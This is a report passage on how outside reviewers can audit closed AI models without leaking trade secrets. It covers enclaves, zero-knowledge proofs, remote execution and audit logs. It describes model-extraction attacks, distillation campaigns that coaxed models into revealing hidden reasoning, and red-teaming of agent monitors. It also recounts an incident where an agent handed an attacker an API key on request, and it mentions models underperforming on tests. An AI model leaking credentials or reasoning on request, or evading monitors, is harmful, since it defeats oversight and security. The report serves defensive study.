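
A rival that steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, but stealing the training methods could improve every model the rival trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a year's lead in methods could match a competitor using nearly three times as much computing power. A thief would still need the chips, data and engineers to use the methods, or a buyer who has them.

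Some training methods stay valuable for only weeks, so a developer could protect them by showing reviewers the training records a few months late. This delay would be fine for a copyright claim, but the records would arrive too late to help decide whether to release the model.

### What probabilities give away

Even a reviewer who never touches the weights can sometimes work out a few of them. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

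**z** = **W** · **g**

Here **g** is the internal list, **z** is the list of scores, and **W** is the layer's table of weights, with a row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the model's width, is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns, so the scores can't all vary independently. With enough of these lists, an outsider can find the model's width by counting the independent patterns. They can also recover the table, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The model's probabilities come from the scores, so they carry much of the same information.

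In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two small commercial models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, with OpenAI's permission and for under $20. This confirmed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They did not extract that model's last layer, but estimated that doing so would cost under $2,000 for one version and under $8,000 for another. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

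The stolen layer would be about 262 million weights in the 65-billion-parameter Llama, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. A competitor would mostly learn the model's approximate size.

A developer can keep most of the benefit of this kind of access while giving away less. To compare two served models by Price and colleagues' method, a reviewer needs the probability of each token in an answer, not the scores of every token that might have come next. Those complete lists of scores give away much more. Slightly more than 2,048 of them were enough to find the width of an open model as wide as babbage, while the limit for babbage itself, through OpenAI's restricted interface, was 4 million queries. A contract that grants "access to probabilities" should therefore specify which probabilities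 and how many.

### Imitation takes volume

A rival can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Moonshot is accused of doing in the Kimi K3 dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) issued a joint advisory on distillation that named the same three companies and three other Chinese ones. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

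These companies allegedly used accounts and resellers that sell access to anybody, so denying reviewers access would not have stopped them. Reviewers also need far fewer answers than the companies allegedly collected. The largest set of transcripts in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment had 3,000 per model, while the campaigns against Claude collected more than 5,000 times as many.

Reviewers add more risk if they can see the reasoning that a developer hides from customers. They want this reasoning because it helps them distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. But it can also help a rival copy an ability that the final answers don't fully show, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people manipulating the company's models into reproducing it. OpenAI has since made this harder, and in its own tests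 the success rate of such attacks fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A reviewer with official access would bypass that protection, so the developer has to rely on the reviewer's security instead.

### Harm to people outside the company

Some reviews can't avoid personal data. NTIA gives the example of a model that recommends whom to lend to, where testing for discrimination may require information about real applicants. Reviewers can collect less and disguise what they store, but some risk remains for applicants, who never asked for the review even though it may protect them. Licensed data raises a similar problem, because a publisher that lets a developer train on its archive may not have agreed to let outsiders read it.

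Leaks about safeguards pose the greatest risk to the public. A reviewer who studies the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons will learn which requests it misses, and that knowledge would be as useful to an attacker as to the developer. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious reviewer could use a version of the model without refusal training to carry out a cyberattack. But testing only the protected version does not show everything a criminal could do with stolen weights. In a comment that NTIA quotes, ARC, the research group from which the evaluator METR grew, argued that auditors should be able to simulate such misuse.

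### The reviewer as a way in

Attackers may find a reviewer easier to break into than a developer. METR (2026) described two incidents at its own organisation that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, but the server held a key to METR's general account for public ones. A flaw in an app built with AI silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, got the key by asking an agent for it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and often produce spurious errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied.

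In May, METR was tipped off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get into frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool normally returned only public data, but a bug could give access to unpublished results. The database also contained outputs from sensitive models, which had been put there by mistake. The hackers tested the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, which an independent security researcher found and reported.

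METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Its outside security consultants confirmed its findings on the stolen key, but METR wrote the public account itself, and some AI companies it works with suggested minor wording changes. Both incidents, as described, put keys and transcripts at risk, but not model weights. A developer who lets reviewers query a model on its own servers, with a spending limit and keys that soon expire, has much less to lose from a break-in at the reviewer's office.

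METR wasn't careless by ordinary standards. A month before the first incident, it had published METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which describes:

- six levels of confidentiality, with animal codenames for unreleased models and separate copies of the evaluation code for each project
- logins that require a physical security key or similar device, mostly from approved computers that run only approved software
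- background checks, and mock questioning to practise not giving anything away
- central monitoring of logs, and outside security tests or audits at least once a year.

Most of this did not cover the personal server. METR has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, and bought more help from its consultants.

METR, whose *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, can afford to hire a security engineer. A university group of five would have to increase its staff by a fifth to do the same. If every developer sets its own security requirements, the group also has to meet several sets. Developers, too, have extra work because their staff must supervise visits and manage accounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single contact person to reduce the work.

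Strict requirements could leave only a few wealthy reviewers, making each more attractive to hackers and harder for developers to replace. Smaller groups could work through a larger group's secure systems, but they would then need its permission as well as the developer's. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) propose in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that national authorities certify reviewers. Certification could spare a small group from proving itself to each new developer, though someone would still have to pay for an engineer to meet the requirements.

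### The case for secrecy, and against it

Developers have good reasons to refuse outside review. They can end a review that turns out to be useless, but they can't undo a leak that shows a rival how to train a better model. The public gets much of the benefit of a review, while the company bears most of the loss from a leak, and a competitor that refuses review avoids that risk. Each reviewer also adds laptops, accounts and people that attackers can target.

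The case is stronger still if a leak would help a hostile government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a country short of advanced chips could use stolen methods to make up for the shortage. They think protecting methods from the most capable states might require isolated buildings, travel restrictions and a ban on anyone working across the most sensitive projects. An outside reviewer who carries a laptop and works for several other clients would not fit those restrictions. *AuditBench* also showed that deeper access doesn't reliably help reviewers find more, so a developer can fairly ask what the public would gain in return for the risk.

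But the company decides what counts as a secret, and that can include evidence of its own mistakes. An outsider who can't see the tests a developer ran can't tell whether it left out the ones that went badly. Tlaie and Farrell point out that commercial priorities and habits of thought limit internal reviews. METR's work supports this. According to its list of publications, its staff spent three weeks in 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both times they found new vulnerabilities, even though the companies had strong reasons to get these systems right.

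Companies in other industries have had to show valuable secrets to outside reviewers. Tlaie and Farrell cite EU rules that give auditors of very large online platforms access to source code, and outside assessments of high-risk medical devices that often cover algorithms and training data. These precedents show that trade secrecy need not rule out outside review, but they don't settle the matter for AI, since few medical devices would interest a foreign intelligence agency.

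Secrecy can also hurt the company that relies on it. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign to extract its models' reasoning, but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). If Moonshot is innocent, it can't easily prove it without showing someone the data from its later training.

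The developers' argument is strongest for training methods, which are easy to steal, slow to lose their value and often irrelevant to the question under review. It is much weaker for failed safety tests and incident records. A rival could learn something from those, but they are what a safety reviewer most needs to see.

### Which secrets a review needs

The demands to "open the model" and "protect our trade secrets" are both too broad to negotiate over. It helps to start with a specific claim about the model or its data and ask what evidence would settle it.

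| Claim | The reviewer needs | The developer can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| "Our hiring model treats men and women alike" | Many outputs, and suitable test cases | Weights, training data, code |
| "This book is not in the dataset" | Searches of the whole dataset, with counts and source records | Weights, training methods, most of the text |
| "The public gets the model that you tested" | Outputs and some probabilities from both versions | Training data, code, full lists of scores |
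| "Nobody could easily retrain the model to help with an attack" | Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | A copy of the weights, most of the training data |
| "We trained on this dataset and nothing else" | Data, code and checkpoints | Very little |

In the first four rows, a developer can give a useful answer without risking its most valuable secrets.

The last row is the hard one, and a "not X" claim depends on it. Random checks reduce how much data the reviewer sees. Re-running 59 of 10,000 equal segments reveals only 0.6% of it. But sampling doesn't protect the weights or the recipe, because each re-run starts from a full checkpoint and usually uses the same code as thousands of other segments.

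## Running a review without handing over data or weights

A reviewer can learn something about a dataset or a model while the developer keeps the files where the reviewer can't copy them. The reviewer gets only the answers to questions. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | The reviewer sees | The developer sees | Who has to trust what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted research connection | Results of permitted operations, such as one layer's activations | Every request and result | The reviewer trusts the developer to connect the right model. The developer trusts that nobody can rebuild the model from the results. |
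| Remote execution with approved outputs | Invented sample data, then approved answers | The reviewer's code and the answers | The reviewer trusts the developer to run the code on the real data. |
| Secure enclave | A result, and a signed statement of what ran | The result, but not necessarily the test | Both trust the maker of the chip. |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A result, a proof and usually the model's architecture | The question, and all its own files | Both trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. |

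A developer could still prepare a cleaned-up set of files for the review, so all four work best if the developer has already published a commitment to the real files.

### One query by remote execution

Suppose a reviewer wants to know how many of a developer's later-training examples came from a rival's model, which is the charge against Moonshot. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a way to ask, using the non-profit's own software, PySyft:

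1. The developer loads the real examples onto a server, along with a mock version that has the same columns and size but invented contents. The reviewer can download only the mock version.
2. The reviewer writes a short program that counts the rows whose "source" column names the rival's model. After testing it on the mock data, the reviewer asks to run it once on the real data.
3. The developer reads the code and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse.
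4. If the developer approves, the program runs on the real examples.
5. The reviewer downloads one number, say 41,327, and never sees a row.

The US government already does something similar in person. At its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, approved researchers work at a secure computer and leave their code with an employee, who reviews it, runs it and sends them the result. A fixed set of queries would be quicker for questions that every reviewer asks, but the developer's engineers would have to do more work for each new question.

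Mock data can mislead the reviewer. If the label column names the rival's model in every mock row but says "batch 7" in some real ones, a program that searches for the name will work on the mock data but undercount that model's rows in the real data. A careful reviewer would first ask for a list of every label used in that column of the real data.

If the developer refuses the code, the reviewer gets no answer. OpenMined expects the two sides to discuss the request and revise it, but the developer makes the final decision and the process includes no appeal. In the tutorial, the developer runs the code on the real data and sees the result before deciding whether to release it. A developer who saw that the result was 41,327 could refuse to release it on security grounds, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether security was the real reason.

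A contract could fix much of this by requiring the developer to approve or reject code before running it and to give written reasons within a few days. It could also have a neutral person settle disputes, as the judge would under the *Bartz* protocol, and let the reviewer publish a list of refusals.

The reviewer also has to trust the number. In the tutorial, the developer uploads the answer itself, so it could falsely enter zero. OpenMined acknowledges that its simplest set-up relies on the developer to provide genuine files, and outlines more elaborate ones that add verification.

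Comparing two counts can expose somebody. Suppose the data is a log of conversations, and a reviewer asks how many customers mentioned a cancer diagnosis, then asks again with one named customer left out. If the count falls by one, the reviewer has learned that customer's diagnosis. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers, it guarantees that

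Pr[answer from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from *D*′ is in *S*]

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count, the developer can achieve this by adding noise that averages about 10 in either direction. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count of 41,327, but it makes the answer useless for checking whether one particular book is in the dataset, because it hides whether any single record is present. Protection also weakens with each answer, as the values of ε add up.

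### Secure enclaves

With a secure enclave, the reviewer relies on a chip instead of on the developer's word. The enclave's memory is encrypted, and the chip holds a signing key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a review in which the reviewer never sees the model and the developer never sees the test:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing that key and measurements (hashes) of the firmware and software it has loaded.
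2. The developer and the reviewer each check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the published image.
3. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and the reviewer does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes all three, then runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the record.
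5. The test produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The design also addresses two problems from earlier in this report. The enclave can quantise the model and sign a statement that links the hashes of the original and the quantised copy. The developer can also run its public service in an enclave, which signs each answer to show that it came from the tested model.

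Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. They compared this setup with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and with a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
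| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much per token. A test that produced 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. Almost all of the delay came from working without a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. It cost more than those cores because it required renting a larger machine.

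Some AI chips now have built-in enclaves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 in which enclave mode cut output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. With slowdowns of this size, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave review of a model that fits on one chip. The largest models don't fit on one chip, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that these enclaves could not span several GPUs. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of a standard H100. Song adds that the protection works only on particular GPUs and not on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some leading developers use.

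Researchers have broken enclaves with side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing or patterns in the encrypted memory. In other attacks, the machine's operator interrupts the enclave at chosen moments, or tampers with a memory module so that two addresses lead to the same place. Chip makers fix many of these flaws, and a reviewer can reject statements from software versions with known flaws. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA's own paper on the H100's enclave mode puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

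That exclusion matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. Enclaves usually protect a customer from a cloud company that has little reason to attack its own machines. If the developer under review owns the machine, it has physical access, plenty of time and possibly a strong motive. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign a false test result. Running the enclave at a third company, as the prototype did, would be safer, but both sides would then have to trust that company. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on several makers' enclaves. A forger would then have to break every enclave, but breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the data or weights.

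### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reviewer that a calculation on secret inputs gave a particular result, without revealing the inputs. No special chip is needed. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that uses such proofs for both training and auditing. An audit has four steps:

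1. *Commitment.* The developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data. A public source of random numbers then sets the order in which the model will train on them.
2. *Computation.* The developer trains the model and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Later the reviewer sends an audit question in the form of a function *F*, and the developer calculates the answer.
3. *Proof.* The developer produces one set of proofs for the training and another for the answer.
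4. *Check.* The reviewer, or anybody else, verifies the proofs against the published commitments.

If *D* is the data and *W* the weights, the reviewer knows the commitments *c*ᴰ and *c*ᵂ, the function *F* and the answer *y*. The proofs show that the developer has a *D* and a *W* for which all of these are true:

- *D* matches *c*ᴰ, and *W* matches *c*ᵂ
- training on *D* produces *W*
- *y* = *F*(*D*, *W*)

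Unlike a commitment alone, the second condition guards against a developer secretly training on an extra file, because the file would change the weights and the developer could not prove that they came from the declared data. However, ZkAudit lets training start from a public pre-trained model, and the proof then doesn't cover the data that model was trained on. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against poisoned data, and it reveals the model's architecture.

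To produce a proof, the developer has to turn every step of the calculation into equations on whole numbers. For example, to prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer shows that there is a remainder *r* for which

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 17 divided by 5, *b* is 3 and *r* is 9, because 34 + 5 = 30 + 9. Careful rounding matters because training makes millions of tiny changes to the weights. With a simpler rule that always rounded down, the accuracy of one image model fell by 11.3 percentage points.

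The models were small. On an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated what several audits would cost on rented computers:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does a recommender system rank one film lower than it should? (accurate to within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
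| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright owner's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommender behave if it had been trained differently? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the developer has to prove two complete training runs. The copyright audit costs about 10 cents an image. At that rate, checking a billion items would cost $100 million for each copyright owner who asked, so an ordinary search under supervision is far more practical for a large dataset.

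### How large the proofs have become

Researchers have made much faster progress in proving what a finished model does than in proving how it was trained. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs of what a model does computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, but that was out of date by November.

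| System | Largest model | Speed | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports FlashProve's speed on a single H100 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using 1,024-token passages in batches of 24. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 test transcripts of about 1,000 tokens each would take around 25 hours, which is practical for an important review.

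Proving inference still adds a large overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times the work of running the model. The overhead used to be far larger. *zkComposer* (2026) measured it at more than 1,500 times for an earlier system, zkGPT. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine could generate in less than a tenth of a second.

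A reviewer would need to check what a FlashProve proof covers. By default, it covers only the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. The proof also applies to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, whose first choice of token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

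Song objects that a company serving the ordinary model would therefore be proving facts about a different one. This is a serious problem for customers who want proof of every reply, but less so for a reviewer, who could test the converted version and then measure how much the public version differs from it. Song's alternative spot-checks the ordinary model's arithmetic. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, and the method has run at full strength only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

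Proofs that don't have to hide a model's weights are easier to produce, but they can leak the weights. Solberg estimates that Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for open-weight models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes milliseconds, but each proof has to include some of the model's weights.

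Training is harder to prove because, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it involves far more computation, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving the operations it covers took 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens. Proving a run of a trillion tokens at that rate would take more than 8,000 years on the same equipment.

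Proving a random sample of the training steps would be much more realistic. As with re-running segments, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 5% of the steps. If each step used 4 million tokens, 59 machines could prove the sample in about 12 days. The reviewer would see no checkpoints or training data, so checking the claim "We trained on this dataset and nothing else" would be much less risky. But a sample this small would probably miss a short burst of training on undeclared data.

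For now the choice depends mostly on what the two sides will trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where the parties will trust only cryptography and want evidence that others can recheck later. It recommends enclaves instead when the parties will trust the hardware.

### Combining safeguards for deeper access

To protect reviews that go beyond black-box access, Tlaie and Farrell would prefer that they take place on the developer's premises. They consider this unfeasible for now because no international body has the authority to send inspectors and governments may suspect foreign reviewers of spying. These objections apply mainly to reviews that cross borders. Outsiders have already worked at OpenAI's offices, in the copyright case brought by writers and after the Hugging Face break-in.

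For remote reviews, they sort the safeguards by what each is meant to protect:

| Aim | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Keep the model and data secret during the work | Secure enclaves, calculations on encrypted data, interfaces that accept only certain queries |
| Stop the results from giving secrets away | Differential privacy, zero-knowledge proofs, isolated test environments |
| Confirm that the reviewer is testing the right model | Hashes, signatures, tamper-evident logs |
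| Confirm that the reported results are genuine | Zero-knowledge proofs, tamper-evident logs, limits on who can issue results |
| Control the whole process | Separate permissions for each role, isolated networks, capped bandwidth, permanent records |

They add legal protections such as non-disclosure agreements with clear penalties, standard terms of engagement, and training that includes simulated breaches. They warn that these measures should not weaken whistleblower protections.

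Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the model and data secret, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The prototype with Llama 3.1 8B showed that they can. Tlaie and Farrell thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, was far from ready for modern language models. Another option, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even a small eight-layer network this way could involve sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

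To match safeguards to threats, Tlaie and Farrell give each threat two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much deliberate intent it requires. An access key accidentally posted online gets the lowest rating on both scales, and government spying gets the highest. The theft of METR's key suggests that reviewers should first deal with attacks that take few resources, since no enclave would have prevented that theft.

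The list is a good starting point, but Tlaie and Farrell did not test the safeguards together, and some of them conflict. For example, permanent records of every query protect the developer but also show it what the reviewer suspects.

### Why a flexible connection can leak the model

Remote execution and enclaves suit a reviewer who already knows what to ask. Research on a model's internals is more exploratory, because the reviewer often chooses each experiment based on the last result. A restricted research connection allows the reviewer to work this way. For example, they might send a prompt and ask for the activations at layer 40, then alter them and see how the reply changes. Tlaie and Farrell point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project that gives researchers this kind of access to large models. It hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't need to keep their weights secret.

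With a closed model, the same requests can reveal the weights. Like the last layer, which Carlini and colleagues copied, much of the rest of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights:

**y** = **W** · **x**

Suppose the reviewer may set **x** and read **y**. If **x** has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, **y** is exactly the first column of **W**. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. For a layer 8,192 values wide, 8,192 such requests copy all 67 million weights in **W**. Banning strange inputs doesn't prevent this, because a reviewer who can read both **x** and **y** on ordinary text can recover **W** by solving equations, given about 8,192 tokens (roughly 20 pages of text) that are different enough from each other.

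A daily upload cap limits this kind of theft no matter which operations the developer allows, because the 8,192 answers total about 134 megabytes, as much as the table itself. But the cap doesn't protect short secrets. The length of the first list of activations reveals the model's width, and a program that appears to calculate an average could hide part of a training recipe in the last few digits. Software can't catch every such trick, because no program can determine, for every possible program, what its outputs reveal.

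The developer's staff could approve each request, but that makes exploration very slow. If approval takes two working days, a 20-day review allows only ten rounds. Approval also lets the developer read the reviewer's tests in advance. An enclave can keep the tests secret, but then the developer can't check them for hidden leaks. In *Attestable Audits*, the reviewer and a regulator agree on the test code, which gives the developer some assurance if it trusts the regulator.

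The exploration might be done inside a sealed enclave. The auditor in the *AuditBench* experiments was an AI agent, and a similar agent could study a closed model's activations freely inside the enclave and send out a one-page report. A page is far too small to hold the weights, but it could hold the key steps of a training method, so the developer would want to read it before the reviewer did.

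## Standard records for datasets, models and training runs

In the remote-execution example, a reviewer undercounted a rival's answers because some rows had the label "batch 7" instead of the rival's name. The reviewer needed a record of what batch 7 was, where it came from and what the developer had done to it before training, because searching the file more carefully would not have corrected the count.

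Reviewers may also need to know who approved a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators have to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who cleared it for release. In many organisations they would have to piece this together from test logs, configuration files and emails.

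A machine-readable record puts each of these facts in a named field that software can find. A reviewer could then check a thousand datasets for missing licences in seconds.

### Croissant for datasets

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, maintains Croissant, a format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and specifies how to read them, so that any compatible program will load them in the same way. It normally doesn't contain the data itself.

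The current version, 1.1, came out on January 29, 2026. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires ten fields, including the dataset's name, creator, licence, publication date and list of files. Most of what a reviewer would want is optional:

- **File hashes.** The specification strongly recommends these for datasets with version numbers.
- **Provenance.** A developer can record what a dataset derives from, which process produced it and who was responsible. This can apply to the whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value, such as a label written by a particular person.
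- **Conditions of use.** Standard codes cover restrictions such as "non-commercial use only".

According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, and large repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle build them in. This count doesn't show how many of the descriptions include provenance, since a repository can generate one from a dataset's existing documentation, which may not cover it. MLCommons also calls Croissant an "active enforcer of data governance", which is too strong because software can read a restriction in a Croissant file and still ignore it.

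MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) describes an extension that adds 20 fields on matters such as data collection, labelling, bias and known limitations. Nineteen of them take free text, even the one for the number of human labels per item. The specification recommends values such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping" for the field on the type of collection. But in its own example, a set of satellite images of burn scars, this field contains the number and size of the images, so software could not use it to sort datasets by how they were collected.

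Croissant also can't handle every kind of file. In such cases, NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allowed researchers submitting to the AI conference to describe only the dataset as a whole and its files. Croissant doesn't describe models, so a reviewer needs another record to find out which models were trained on a dataset.

### SPDX and CycloneDX for models and their parts

Many software companies keep a "software bill of materials", an inventory of a program's components with their versions, suppliers and licences. If someone finds a security flaw in a component, the company can look up every product that contains it. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. A developer who discovered pirated books in a dataset could look up every model trained on it.

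The two dominant formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, introduced by the software security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX is now also a standard of the industry body Ecma. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that both are widely adopted for software. Organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

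SPDX gained its AI and dataset sections with version 3.0 in April 2024. The working group that wrote them considered 103 possible fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. The model fields include training, settings, test scores, limitations and energy use. The dataset fields include the source, the collection process, known biases and whether the data contains sensitive personal information. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are required, because the group cared more about getting people to use the format than about making it complete.

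SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only, and had not announced a final version in its *News & Announcements* by October 12. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the candidate adds sections on hardware, operations and other topics, and increases the number of ways to link two items from 59 to 76. An earlier version of SPDX is already an international standard, but version 3.0 was still a draft at the International Organization for Standardization in 2026 (ISO, 2026).

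A CycloneDX record of a model contains much the same information. It identifies the model and its licence, and can include a model card (a summary of the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations) and links to code and papers.

Rajbahadur and colleagues collected 46 requirements from eight studies of compliance, risk and supply chains, and found that SPDX 3.0 could represent all of them. The people who did the matching had worked on the standard, which makes the result less convincing. The study also found that version 3.0 has no fields for a model's configuration or deployment, which were postponed until 3.1, and no way to state explicitly who took part in testing. When a large software company tried the format, automatic tools could fill in only 40% of the fields for models it had obtained from others.

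An inventory also describes only a single point in time, so a reviewer needs a log to learn whether the legal department approved a dataset before or after training began.

### A log that exposes edits

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format for such a log. Each entry has these core fields:

- an entry number and the time
- the system and the person or program responsible
- the type of event
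- identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment
- free-form details
- the hash of the previous entry, the entry's own hash and, optionally, a signature.

Software writes most of the technical entries. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that works with Hugging Face's training software. The developer adds a few lines to the training script to set up a callback, a function that the training software runs at set moments. The callback makes an entry when fine-tuning starts and ends, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation and whenever the software saves a checkpoint. The entries include the latest scores and settings such as the learning rate and random seed.

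People make the other entries by typing a command to approve a step, waive a normal requirement or attest that something is true. They have to give the name of the person responsible, the reasons and what the decision covers.

Different industries could add their own rules to this common core through "profiles". A profile for high-risk systems, for example, might require approval before any deployment, or regular checks that the model's behaviour hasn't drifted. A hospital regulator and a banking regulator could then ask for different evidence in the same log format.

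The hashes link the entries into a chain. For entry *i*,

hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ ∘ hashᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ∘ again means "joined end to end". The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" because it has no predecessor. Each hash therefore depends on everything that came before it.

Ojewale and colleagues describe the library as a proof of concept and leave the study of how auditors would use the logs to future work.

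### One model, from two datasets to release

Suppose a company makes Heron, a fictional homework assistant for schools. It trains Heron on public web pages and on example answers bought from a contractor. This is its log, with the hashes shortened to three characters:

| Entry | Event | Details | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset registered | Web pages, version 1.2 | GENESIS | a41 |
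| 2 | Dataset registered | Homework answers, version 3.0 | a41 | 5d2 |
| 3 | Approval | Head of legal allows training on both, but the homework answers for research only | 5d2 | c08 |
| 4 | Training started | Both datasets, code version, settings | c08 | 91e |
| 5 | Checkpoint saved | Final weights, with hash 2fb | 91e | 3b7 |
| 6 | Evaluation | Weights 2fb refused 97% of requests to cheat in an exam | 3b7 | f60 |
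| 7 | Approval | Head of safety allows release to schools | f60 | 18d |
| 8 | Deployment completed | Weights 2fb, standing instructions version 4 | 18d | d3a |

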